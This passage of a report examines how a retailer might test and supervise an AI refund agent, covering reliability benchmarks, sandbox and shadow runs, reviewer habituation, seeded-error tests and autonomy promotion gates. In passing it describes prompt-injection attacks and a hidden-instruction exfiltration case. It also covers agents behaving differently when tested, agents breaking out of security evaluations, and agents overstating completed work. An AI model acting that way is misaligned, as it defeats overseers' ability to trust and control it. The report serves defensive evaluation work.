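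The retailer needs a success rate much higher than 80 percent. It should not estimate that rate from the curve for Opus 4.6, because refunds are not software tasks and the curve fits short tasks poorly. Even if the curve applied, it would predict about 96 percent success on tasks that take a person three minutes, as a refund review does, and a 4 percent failure rate would be too high for the agent to pay refunds without approval. METR publishes no 99 percent horizon. Measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

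A few tasks can also change a headline score. When METR (2026) released the current version of its test suite in January, only 31 of the 228 tasks took eight hours or longer. Leaving out the public tasks cuts the 50 percent horizon of Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspects that the drop mainly reflects the influence of a small number of tasks. METR has since added newer models to the tracker, where it warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

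### The same task, five times

A retailer also wants to know whether the agent would decide the same request the same way tomorrow. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The tests used 165 general assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark. In the airline tasks, agents talk to a simulated customer and can change bookings and issue refunds. The researchers left out the other 24 airline tasks in τ-bench because an earlier check had found errors in them.

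Each model attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed the data format, and gave each tool call a 20 percent chance of failing. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was. A language model then checked the records for violations, such as a refund of the wrong amount.

The outcome consistency score for each task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. Five successes in five runs give a score of 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Five failures also give 1, because an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent, so the score is only useful alongside the agent's accuracy.

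Over the 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on the customer-service tasks and almost none on GAIA. Consistency of outcomes stayed low across all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents handled failing tools well, but some did noticeably worse when the same request was worded differently, which matters for a retailer whose customers all write differently.

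Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model tested, though severe violations were rare. On the customer-service tasks, most agents' stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. A retailer that let an agent pay refunds whenever it reported high confidence would be relying on a weak signal.

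Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their study covers only two benchmarks, with one agent program for each, and that the language model that judged violations can make mistakes. They also acknowledge that it leaves out deliberate attacks. The finding that reliability lags behind accuracy is better supported than any prediction for a particular refund agent.

An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent fails on a few kinds of task or at random. Suppose two agents each get 80 percent of runs right. One always succeeds on four-fifths of the tasks and always fails on the rest, so the chance that five runs of a randomly chosen task all succeed is 80 percent. The other has an 80 percent chance of success on every run of every task, so its chance of succeeding on all five runs is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. The first agent is much easier to manage, because the retailer can find the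 tasks it fails and send them to an employee.

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) measures this chance that every run succeeds and examines three possible causes of variation. The model's output and its environment can vary randomly, the instructions can be ambiguous, or the agent can choose a different plan each time. The ambiguity may come from the retailer's own policy. If the policy does not specify whether a damaged box counts as a damaged product, the agent may refund one customer and refuse the next, as employees might well do too.

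### Tests in the retailer's own environment

The retailer can build a sandbox with its own refund policy, a copy of the order database and a test version of the payment service. This tests the actual configuration, which no public benchmark does. The World Economic Forum wants the evidence labeled with the version of the system that produced it, and wants the agent to perform consistently across runs. It also suggests using the sandbox to rehearse alerts, escalation and shutdown, since people have to carry these out under pressure.

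Past requests make good test cases because the retailer knows how they ended. It should have someone check the old decisions, because otherwise an employee's mistake would count as the correct answer. The tests also need more than routine requests, and Hsu and colleagues would add difficult cases, cases just outside the agent's domain, unclear instructions, outdated data, failing tools and slow handoffs to people. For the retailer, one important case is a payment service that times out after recording a pending refund, because the customer may get two refunds if the agent tries again.

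An agent may also answer correctly using information it had no right to see, as *CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026), a single-author framework for evaluating enterprise agents, points out. A refund test that compares only the final amounts would miss this, so the team should also examine the tool calls, including which orders the agent opened.

Sure also distinguishes a record of an action from proof that a control worked. In one example, a finance agent may prepare a $75,000 payment, but the instruction must not go out until the required approval exists. The retailer can test its own hold by submitting the same refund twice, first without an employee's acceptance and then with it. The service should pay only the second time. The second submission is needed because a hold that never releases a payment would also pass the first.

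Sandbox tests are good at finding configuration faults and showing whether a change has broken something. They are weaker evidence of the error rate in live operation, because the team chose the test cases. Hsu and colleagues recommend reporting with each result how closely the test matched the real deployment, including its data, permissions, response times and users.

### Hostile input

Ordinary test cases come from customers who want a refund and mostly tell the truth, whereas an attacker keeps writing messages until one works. The retailer should therefore have someone attack the agent with hidden instructions in an attached file, a false claim that a supervisor has agreed, or a request for the details of somebody else's order. Sure's list of scenarios also includes planting false information in an agent's memory, but this doesn't apply to the refund agent because it keeps no memory between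 requests.

A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed attack is much weaker evidence that none exists. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents, repeats each adversarial test four times, and its results show that one attempt is too few. If an attack succeeds in one of four runs, a tester who looks at only one of those runs has a 25 percent chance of seeing it succeed. The chance rises to 50 percent with two runs and 75 percent with three.

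*V³AST-Bench* states that even four failed attacks do not establish that the agent is safe. If the runs are independent, an attack that works 53 percent of the time has a 5 percent chance of failing four times in a row.

The benchmark counts a case only if the agent also passed a paired capability test in all four runs. The retailer needs a similar check, because an agent that refused every refund would resist every attempt at fraud but be useless.

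Hostile tests are useful for deciding which permissions to remove, but they don't provide an estimate of how much fraud to expect, because the testers choose the attacks.

### Live requests whose outputs nobody uses

In a shadow run, the agent receives real requests as they arrive, but nobody acts on its output. Employees handle every request as usual without seeing what the agent proposed. The retailer then compares the agent's proposals with the employees' decisions. At the retailer's volume, a week provides 1,000 cases with the real mix of products, complaints and spelling.

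This is the best evidence of the ordinary error rate that the retailer can get before launch. When the agent and the employee disagree, either may be wrong, so a second employee has to decide. The retailer should also check a sample of the cases in which they agree, because both can make the same mistake. During the run, the agent must have no tool that could change a real record or start a real payment.

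A shadow run can't show how customers react to the agent. They never see its replies, so they don't ask follow-up questions or learn which wording produces a refund. It also can't show how employees behave when a proposal is already on the screen, which requires separate tests of the reviewers. It still carries risk because the agent reads real customers' data.

### How many cases are enough

Suppose the retailer wants to know whether the agent could one day pay refunds without approval. On its figures, that would be cheaper than approval if fewer than about 2.3 percent of the proposals were wrong. It checks *n* independent cases and finds no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the error rate at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

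(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With 100 clean cases, the bound is about 3 percent, which is above the break-even rate. The retailer needs about 128 clean cases to bring it down to that rate.

A few errors raise the requirement quickly. If the retailer finds two errors in 200 cases, the observed error rate is 1 percent, but the upper bound is about 3.1 percent. An agent with a true error rate of 3.1 percent would make two or fewer errors in about one such test out of 20. The retailer's agent therefore fails because the upper bound is above the limit, even though the observed rate is less than half the limit.

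| Errors found | Cases needed | Observed error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 128 | 0% |
| 1 | about 202 | 0.5% |
| 2 | about 269 | 0.7% |
| 3 | about 331 | 0.9% |

With a small test, the retailer would also probably reject a good agent. An agent with a true error rate of 1 percent has only a 28 percent chance of handling 128 cases in a row without an error. With 1,000 cases, the retailer could accept up to 15 errors and still keep the upper bound just below the break-even rate. The same agent would pass that test about 95 percent of the time. Checking 1,000 cases costs as much as a week of approvals.

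These bounds hold only if the cases are independent. Running the same 26 tasks five times gives 130 results but not 130 independent cases, because an agent that misunderstands one task may fail it all five times. Ten wordings of the same complaint have the same problem. Repeated runs are useful for measuring consistency, but estimating the error rate requires different requests.

The retailer also has to count every attempt. An agent at the break-even error rate has about a 5 percent chance of passing the 128-case test by luck. If the team tests ten prompt versions at that error rate, each on new cases, the chance that at least one passes is about 39 percent. The team should choose a version first and then run the final test once, on requests it has not used before.

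There is no agreed number of repetitions for testing agents. Hsu and colleagues list this as an open research question, particularly for agents whose behaviour varies or whose errors could be serious. The calculation above gives a minimum for one purpose, and the retailer could reasonably ask for more than 95 percent confidence.

### Disasters too rare to test for

Some failures are so serious that a limit of 2.3 percent is too high. To show with the same confidence that such a failure happens in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases, the retailer would need about 30,000 cases without one. That is 30 weeks of requests, and checking them would cost $45,000. Even a rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean one such failure about every ten weeks.

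A pilot of ordinary length can't supply that evidence, so the retailer has to limit the damage instead of estimating its probability. For payments, it can rely on the cap on each refund and the weekly limit. To limit a leak of customer data, it needs a different control, such as a credential that opens only the order named in the current request.

The rationale should state the ordinary error rate separately from the maximum loss. The team estimates the error rate from a sample, and a larger sample can narrow the bound. The maximum loss depends on a limit that software enforces, which the team can test by trying to exceed it.

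### When test results do not carry over

A test sample provides little information about the kinds of cases it leaves out. If the retailer tests the agent in March, the sample may miss the returns that follow Christmas. Suppose a tenth of live requests are in a language that the test did not include, and the agent gets 20 percent of them wrong. These requests alone add two percentage points to the overall error rate. Even a test with no errors on the other requests would not reveal this problem, and adding more cases of the same kind would not help.

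The agent may also behave differently when it is being tested. The World Economic Forum tells evaluators to allow for deceptive behaviour during evaluation, and Hsu and colleagues ask how benchmarks can stay trustworthy when agents can recognise a test. Even if the agent does not intend to deceive anyone, invented names, tidy order numbers and an empty message history may be enough to change its output. Real requests contain fewer such clues. If the agent does much better in the sandbox than in the shadow run, the retailer should rely on the shadow run results, though the difference could also come from easier cases in the sandbox.

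A test environment can also be less isolated than its owners believe. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that agents in security evaluations had broken into the systems of real organisations. Those agents were attempting far more aggressive tasks than refunds, but a retailer's sandbox can fail more simply, for example if someone copies a live payment key into it with the other settings. A test refund would then send real money to customers.

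The retailer can reduce this risk by giving the sandbox credentials that the live payment service rejects and by blocking network connections to anything except the test systems. After each test, someone should compare the live payment records with the refunds that employees approved. An unexplained payment means that the sandbox can reach the live payment service, and the team should stop testing until it finds out how.

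## Whether human approval works as a control

The approval deployment depends on an employee noticing when a proposed refund is wrong. The retailer has assumed that its reviewers catch 80 percent of wrong proposals. Nobody has measured that rate, and research on people who supervise machines gives reasons to expect a lower one.

### Why a reliable machine is hard to supervise

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what happens when designers automate the parts of a job they can and leave the rest to a person. The person mostly watches for faults and takes over when one occurs. If the system rarely fails, the operator gets little practice and loses track of what the system is doing, so a more reliable system can make the operator worse at noticing and handling faults.

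An employee who has decided refund requests for years knows the policy and the usual tricks. After a year of accepting the agent's proposals, that employee may have forgotten some of this, and a new colleague may never have learned it.

Psychologists call the loss of attention "automation complacency." A related problem, "automation bias," is using a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. People may overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it, or follow a wrong recommendation.

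Skitka and colleagues measured the first kind of mistake in a 1999 flight-simulation experiment in which one group had an automated aid that warned of problems and the other had none. When the aid failed to give a warning, the group using it missed 41 percent of the problems, while the unaided group missed 3 percent, according to *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026), an essay on oversight of coding agents. Accepting a wrong refund is the second kind of mistake, so the retailer cannot use 41 percent to estimate what its own staff would miss.

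The essay also describes Norman Mackworth's experiments of 1948 to 1950, in which people watched for rare signals. Their detection rate fell sharply within the first 30 minutes. A refund reviewer who spends three minutes on each case handles only ten cases in that time, but reading a claim is more active work than watching a dial, so the reviewer's attention may not decline as quickly.

### How people supervise agents now

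Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how users supervise Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in everyday use. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default, but users could switch to automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent for users with 750 sessions.

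Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. It argues that a rule requiring approval of every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer.

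The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* interprets the figures less favourably, saying that experienced users grant more freedom but do not intervene much more often. The figures fit both readings, because the interruption rate nearly doubled but about 91 percent of turns still ran without an interruption. An interruption also does not always mean that the user caught a mistake. The most common reason, at 32 percent, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, and another 17 percent came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

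These data are weak evidence about the retailer's reviewers. A programmer who supervises Claude Code set the task, wants the result and can run the code to see if it works. An employee in a refund queue reviews strangers' claims all day and can't test them this way. Anthropic warns that the shift towards monitoring may be slower, or take another form, where checking the work requires as much expertise as doing it. The data don't show how many harmful actions users let through, and stepping in later does not help once a refund has gone out.

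A second Anthropic study, described in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), comes closer to measuring a catch rate. In it, 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what behaviour was under study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect, because only the text had changed.

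Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, in which a separate AI classifier checks each action, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0 percent, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused six commands that auto mode allowed, so using both would have blocked 943, or 89.6 percent.

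Anthropic sells the product and ran the study to support a change in its default settings. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer with a real database. Simon Willison, an independent software developer, accepts that constant prompts tire people out. But he also notes in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) that the classifier missed 11 percent of the commands, and he asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about resistance to prompt injection.

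Evidence from real work points in a similar direction. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects. The approval rate rose from 27.9 percent in the earliest tenth of each person's reviews to 42.4 percent in the latest tenth, while the average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22 percent.

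The reviewers could have been right to approve more of the agents' code if it had improved. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of quality and cannot rule out that it did. They think habituation fits better, because the people whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut back most on comments. Approval of code written by people fell in the same projects over roughly the same months, so the reviewers had not become more lenient about everything. They still approved fewer than half of the agents' submissions.

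### Configured and effective autonomy

People can stop reviewing an agent's proposals while the approval gate stays on. Hsu and colleagues therefore move a deployment from T2, the tier with human approval, to T3 when its log shows that reviewers accept proposals reflexively. A deployment stays in T2 only if reviewers take time over their decisions, sometimes edit proposals and sometimes reject them.

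Reclassifying a deployment as T3 shows that supervision has been lost, but the tier may still overstate how well the deployment is controlled. A properly designed T3 agent identifies doubtful cases and refers them to a person. The retailer's approval agent sends every refund to the same queue without marking the doubtful ones. If reviewers stop reading the queue, the deployment has neither the check that defines T2 nor the request for help that defines T3. It could be more dangerous than the agent that pays without approval under a cap, even though both are T3.

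Three figures from the log can warn the retailer that this is happening.

| Indicator | Warning sign | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Time to approval | Reviewers accept most cases in seconds | The cases are simple or the screen is clear |
| Edit rate | Reviewers almost never change an amount or a reply | The drafts are good |
| Rejection rate | Reviewers reject far fewer proposals than the known error rate would suggest | The agent has improved |

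The rejection rate is more informative if the retailer already has an estimate of the agent's error rate. Suppose the shadow run found 5 percent of proposals to be wrong. Reviewers who caught 80 percent of those errors would reject about 40 of 1,000 proposals. If they reject only ten, and all ten were wrong, they are catching about 20 percent. Without the estimate, ten rejections could also mean that the reviewers are careful and the agent makes few errors.

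Anthropic found the same ambiguity in its own records. Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, but most of those prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. Interviews and a survey reported in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggest that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to get work done rather than trust in the agent.

The retailer should also measure time to approval from when an employee opens a case, not from when the agent submits it, so that time in the queue doesn't count as review. In the open-source study, the median delay between a submission and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, even as comments became rarer. Yu and colleagues think the submissions probably spent longer in a queue and got less active inspection.

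Hsu and colleagues also propose recording whether the screen names the affected resource and shows the consequences, and having someone recheck a sample of decisions. They have not established what values should move a deployment from T2 to T3. These thresholds still need field testing and would differ by task, since a suitable review time for a refund would be far too short for a loan application.

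### Measuring the catch rate with seeded errors

The retailer can measure attention directly by giving reviewers proposals that it knows are wrong. Hsu and colleagues call this habituation testing. The test works like this:

1. The team takes old requests and writes refund proposals with known mistakes, such as the wrong item, a duplicate payment or an amount above the policy limit.
2. It marks each one in the payment service, where reviewers can't see the mark, and checks that the service will not release a marked refund even after someone accepts it.
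3. It mixes the marked proposals into the ordinary queue.
4. It records whether the reviewer accepts, corrects or rejects each one, and then discards the proposal.

A correction counts as a catch if it removes the mistake. The team also needs to check how often reviewers reject correct proposals, because a reviewer who rejected everything would have a perfect catch rate.

The retailer's 1,000 approvals take 50 hours a week. Suppose it adds 50 seeded errors and reviewers catch 40 of them. Reviewing them takes another 2.5 hours and costs $75. The catch rate is 80 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 67 to 89 percent. Under the earlier break-even formula, this interval puts the error rate above which approval pays for itself between 2.1 and 2.8 percent.

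If a later test finds that reviewers catch only 15 of 50, the rate has fallen to 30 percent. Each review then prevents an average loss of 0.3 × $80 = $24 for every wrong proposal, and approval pays only when the agent's error rate exceeds

$1.50 ÷ $24 = 6.25 percent

If 5 percent of proposals were wrong, approval at the original catch rate would save the retailer $1,700 a week, but at the lower rate it would cost $300 a week more than having no approval. If the retailer's reviewers only matched the 13.6 percent catch rate in Anthropic's experiment, almost 14 percent of proposals would have to be wrong for approval to break even.

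These figures assume that reviewers still spend three minutes on each case. Inattentive reviewers may work much faster. A reviewer who spends 20 seconds on each case and catches 30 percent of errors costs about 17 cents a case, which, judged by average losses, would pay for itself at an error rate of only 0.7 percent. The danger is that the retailer mistakes this quick look for a careful check and gives the agent a higher cap or wider access because of it.

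Fifty seeded errors are enough to detect a fall in the reviewers' catch rate from 80 to 30 percent, but too few to reliably detect a small fall. The retailer would need about 290 seeded errors in each of the two periods to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 80 to 70 percent. With only fifty, it would also learn little about how well reviewers catch each type of error. If they catch eight of ten duplicate payments, the 95 percent confidence interval for that type runs from about 49 to 94 percent.

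Planting errors to test reviewers can change how carefully they review. If 1 percent of the agent's 1,000 weekly proposals are wrong, reviewers normally see ten errors a week. Adding 50 in one week makes errors six times as common, and reviewers may look harder once they keep finding them. Adding five a week for ten weeks would disturb the work less, but the result would arrive later, and the average could hide a decline in reviewers' performance over that period. The planted errors must also resemble real ones, because catching an obvious mistake, such as an $8,000 refund for a kettle, shows little about whether reviewers would catch a realistic one.

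Staff should know that the retailer uses seeded errors, but not which cases contain them. Hsu and colleagues call for labour protections and safeguards against using the results to punish people. A low catch rate may come from the workload or a poorly designed screen, and reviewers who fear discipline may start rejecting good refunds. One of the draft's open research questions is whether such tests predict how people handle unusual cases in real operations.

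### Hard limits compared with an inattentive supervisor

When supervision is weak, an agent that acts without human approval may be safer, as long as software limits what it can do, as Hsu and colleagues argue about tier T4. For example, a payment service enforces a limit as strictly on the thousandth request as on the first.

Suppose the earlier attack, with 500 fraudulent claims worth $40,000, happened in a single day. The retailer normally refunds at most about $11,400 a day, so it could set a daily limit of $12,000.

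| Control | Fraudulent refunds paid |
|---|---|
| Reviewers who catch 80% | $8,000 |
| Reviewers who catch 30% | $28,000 |
| No reviewers, daily limit of $12,000 | At most $12,000 |

The limit does better than the inattentive reviewers and slightly worse than the attentive ones, even if every dollar goes to fraud. But at three minutes each, 500 extra cases would take reviewers another 25 hours, and the queue would hold back many of the payments until someone noticed the pattern. If reviewers hurried to clear the queue, their catch rate would probably fall.

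The argument holds only if software can measure the harm, as it can with money. The retailer must also be able to afford the largest loss the limit allows, and must have tested the limit. Stopping must be safe too. A refund can wait until the next day, but a hospital agent that stops halfway through changing a prescription may leave the patient worse off. Someone must also examine the payments afterwards, because fraud that made up 5 percent of ordinary volume would never reach the daily limit and could continue for months.

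One objection is that the table's comparison is unfair because the retailer can use both reviewers and a daily limit. Even an inattentive reviewer catches some fraud that the limit alone would let through, so poor supervision is a reason to add limits while keeping the reviewers. Whether to keep them depends partly on cost, since the $1,500 a week spent on them might buy better checks after payment, and partly on whether their presence makes managers less willing to pay for strict limits. No study compares the two arrangements on the same work, so the claim that T4 can be safer rests on reasoning and on evidence that supervisors fail.

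A limit on each action can also miss harm that builds up over several steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable, but the message contains the invoice rows the user wanted to withhold.

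Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records where the contents of each file came from and compares the planned action with the user's restriction. It detected 89.2 percent of 120 violations in their tests. When they also used it to block actions, the share of unsafe effects that one agent carried out fell from 43.3 to 5.0 percent. Such a monitor can do more than a simple cap, but it still lets some violations through and, unlike a daily limit, doesn't fix the largest possible loss in advance.

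Auto mode is not a hard limit either, because its classifier is a model that can misjudge commands. Anthropic reports that, among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested. A model graded the sessions. Users had also chosen their own mode, so some of the difference may reflect riskier work in the manual sessions. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Willison would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

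Restrictions on an agent's access take work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but demanding, since each new capability needs its own configuration. An organisation that finds this tiresome may widen the permissions for convenience, and the restrictions then provide little protection in practice, much like an approval gate that everyone clicks through.

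Naming an approver may not settle who is responsible for a mistake. Ben Green, who examined 41 policies on human oversight of algorithms in 2022, argued that such oversight can shift blame onto the person who clicked approve, according to *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp*. A reviewer with three minutes and a poor screen has little control over the outcome. If the retailer removes the reviewers, it should name the person who sets the limits and accepts the remaining loss.

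### Fewer gates, rotated reviewers and clearer screens

The most obvious remedy is to cut the number of approvals. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited budget and compares a guard that escalates five actions a day with one that escalates five hundred. A malicious action is easier to spot among five. The comparison is only an illustration, but the fall from 17 to 5 percent in Anthropic's test is consistent with it. Fewer prompts may still not be enough, since people in that test approved about 83 percent of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

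People may pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the agent's plans, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. But users may reject a plan just because they don't like it, so the gap does not measure how well they find errors.

The retailer could require approval only for refunds above a certain amount, for repeat claimants and for messages that resemble earlier fraud. If that covered 200 of the 1,000 weekly cases, reviewers could spend six minutes on each in 20 hours a week. The other 800 would go out unchecked, so the retailer would first need a cap and a daily limit. It should also send a few randomly chosen small refunds to reviewers, because otherwise it would learn nothing about errors below the threshold. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests considering reversibility when deciding permissions, as the retailer already does by requiring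 approval for payments but not for looking up orders.

Rotating reviewers has less evidence behind it. Yu and colleagues recommend that teams limit how many of an agent's submissions one person handles and take a second look at long runs of approvals. They tested neither measure, but they found that approvals rose more with each reviewer's experience than with the passage of time, which gives rotation some support. However, a newcomer may know the refund policy less well than the person they replace. Shorter shifts might help more if attention mainly declines within a session, as it did in Anthropic's experiment. Fifty refund cases take two and a half hours, so the retailer could compare how many seeded errors reviewers catch in the first hour and the third.

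The most direct evidence supports better approval screens. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of file damage by agents. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had approved actions automatically. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, such as when it showed a command but not its effect on the files. A prompt to run a setup script can look routine whatever the script contains.

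Hossain and colleagues tested what an approval prompt should show. Each of 80 unpaid volunteers saw one of four screens and judged 12 proposed actions, half of them unsafe.

| Screen | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
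| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The last screen shows the combined effect of the planned action and links it to the earlier steps that support it. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. After adjustment, arranging the same facts around the consequence reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the 95 percent interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the arrangement may have had no effect. Both of the fuller screens took much more mental effort than the short description.

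Half of the proposals in the study were unsafe, and sessions lasted about 20 minutes, so the study does not show whether the benefit would last through months of mostly correct refunds. Seventeen more seconds per case would cost the retailer about $140 a week. If the benefit did last, the 31-point rise in the catch rate between the first and last screens would save more than that when more than 0.6 percent of proposals were wrong.

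For a refund, the screen could show the customer's claim, the item and price, any earlier refund on the order, the relevant policy rule and a note that the retailer cannot recover the payment. These facts should come directly from the payment service and order database, because an agent that has misread the order would repeat its mistake in a summary. Hsu and colleagues also suggest forcing reviewers to engage when a case meets a defined hazard. For a large refund, the retailer could make reviewers enter their own amount before they see the agent's figure. Reviewers would then do part of the original task themselves, and the retailer could plant errors to test whether the extra minutes help them catch more mistakes.

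## Raising, lowering and renewing the agent's autonomy

Once the retailer has an approval log and a measured catch rate, it can reconsider how much autonomy and authority it gave the agent at the start. A promotion gives the agent more of either because evidence supports it, and a demotion takes some away after a warning sign. The rationale for the agent's current level can also expire when the deployment changes or an agreed period ends, and the organisation must then justify that level again.

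*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* calls for promotion evidence when a change would allow at least one consequential request that the old limits would have stopped. By that test, even raising a refund cap from $50 to $60 is a promotion, although the agent stays at the same autonomy level.

### Promotion gates

A promotion gate is a condition, set in advance, that evidence must meet before an agent's autonomy or authority increases. The World Economic Forum tells teams to write the gates while designing the deployment. The evidence should cover usefulness as well as safety, for example by comparing the agent's accuracy or speed with employees'.

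An agent that passes the gate gains autonomy only if live monitoring also indicates that it is stable and the person accountable for the risk approves the increase. The Forum leaves the numerical thresholds to each organisation. Its gates are recommendations that still need testing in practice.

Khan and K S (2026), in *Soei*, an October preprint from Intel, propose more specific gates for coding agents.

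| Level | What the agent may do | Evidence required first |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Propose code | None |
| L1 | Edit files with a person's approval | A record that separates successful edits from attempted ones, and a report of how often work goes unchecked |
| L2 | Edit and hand back work without approval of each step | Proof or a visible warning for every claim of completion, few unchecked results, no leaked credentials |
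| L3 | Run several sessions and agents that build on each other's work | A trace of every handoff, and proof for at least 95% of completed claims |
| L4 | Merge and release code within a policy | Signed records of origin, tests against known answers, and automatic loss of the level if results worsen |

The gates depend on separating an agent's claim that it has finished from independent evidence that it has. Khan and K S examined 45 working sessions and estimated that 23.4 percent of code-editing episodes ended with no check after the last edit (95 percent interval 17.1 to 35.7). The agent marked 322 to-do items complete after editing code, and 136 of them (42.2 percent) had a check between the edit and the mark, below the 95 percent proposed for L3.

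The researchers measured these baselines from one developer using one product, VS Code's Copilot agent. Their prototype records that a check ran but not whether it passed, which means a failed test counts as proof. They have not built the software that would enforce the gates, so for now the levels are a proposal.

If the agent reports creating a refund, the retailer's team should confirm it by finding the matching entry in the payment service. In the coding sessions, 40 of 3,548 requested edits never succeeded, so a log of requests alone would have overstated what the agent did.

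Two other designs promote an agent one kind of work at a time. In *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), each skill has its own autonomy level. The agent begins by observing, and promotion then requires evidence of competence at that skill and a recorded human authorisation. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) proposes an agent for network faults that moves up only after it has stayed above the threshold on every metric for a minimum period. At its fourth level, the agent acts without human involvement, but only on approved categories of fault.

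### One log that supports opposite decisions

After four weeks of the approval deployment, the retailer's log contains 4,000 proposals, of which reviewers corrected 40. An error rate of 1 percent would be the obvious reading, but the log counts only the mistakes that reviewers noticed. The retailer can estimate the rest with its catch rate:

estimated error rate = corrected proposals ÷ (catch rate × all proposals)

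| | Reviewers catch 80% | Reviewers catch 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected | 40 | 40 |
| Estimated errors in total | 50 | 133 |
| Estimated error rate | 1.25% | 3.3% |
| Wrong refunds paid in four weeks | $800 | About $7,500 |
| Weekly cost without approval | $1,000 | $2,667 |
| Weekly cost with the present reviewers | $1,700 | $3,367 |
| Weekly cost if reviewers caught 80% | $1,700 | $2,033 |

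At a catch rate of 80 percent, approval breaks even when the agent's error rate is 2.3 percent, and the actual rate is well below that. Removing approval would save $700 a week, which supports letting the agent pay by itself under a cap.

The 30 percent error rate is above that break-even point, so the retailer should repair its review process before it considers promoting the agent. With reviewers this inattentive, removing approval altogether would save $700 a week. A manager who compared only that option with the present arrangement would dismiss the reviewers and let an agent with a high error rate pay customers directly. Restoring the catch rate to 80 percent would be cheaper than either option, provided the retailer spent less than about $630 a week on better screens or slower reviews.

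Removing approval saves $700 in both columns because the log alone is enough to calculate the current reviewers' value. They cost $6,000 and stopped 40 wrong refunds worth $3,200. The catch rate is needed to decide whether the agent is good enough to work without them or they are missing too many wrong refunds. With 40 corrections in 4,000 proposals, the decision changes at a catch rate of about 43 percent.

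The catch rate is an estimate. If reviewers caught 40 of 50 seeded errors, the 95 percent interval for the catch rate implies an agent error rate between 1.1 and 1.5 percent. The separate count of 40 corrections could also be unusually low by chance. Combining the pessimistic ends of both ranges gives an error rate of about 2.0 percent, still below the break-even rate. If reviewers caught only 15 of 50 seeded errors, the range is roughly 2.3 to 5.2 percent, and promotion would be hard to defend.

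A second check, which needs no seeded errors, can confirm the result. The retailer could ask another employee to re-examine 500 of the 3,960 proposals that reviewers accepted unchanged, at a cost of $750. If reviewers catch 80 percent of wrong refunds, this sample should contain one or two. If they catch 30 percent, it should contain about 12. If the retailer treated five or more as a sign of poor review, it would draw the wrong conclusion about 1 percent of the time in either case, provided the second employee checks carefully. That employee should also look at the 40 corrections, since a reviewer may have changed a refund that was right.

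### Promotion by type of refund

The retailer can raise the agent's autonomy for only some types of proposal. Suppose 3,000 of the proposals were for single damaged items and 1,000 were for part of a larger order, where the agent has to work out discounts and postage.

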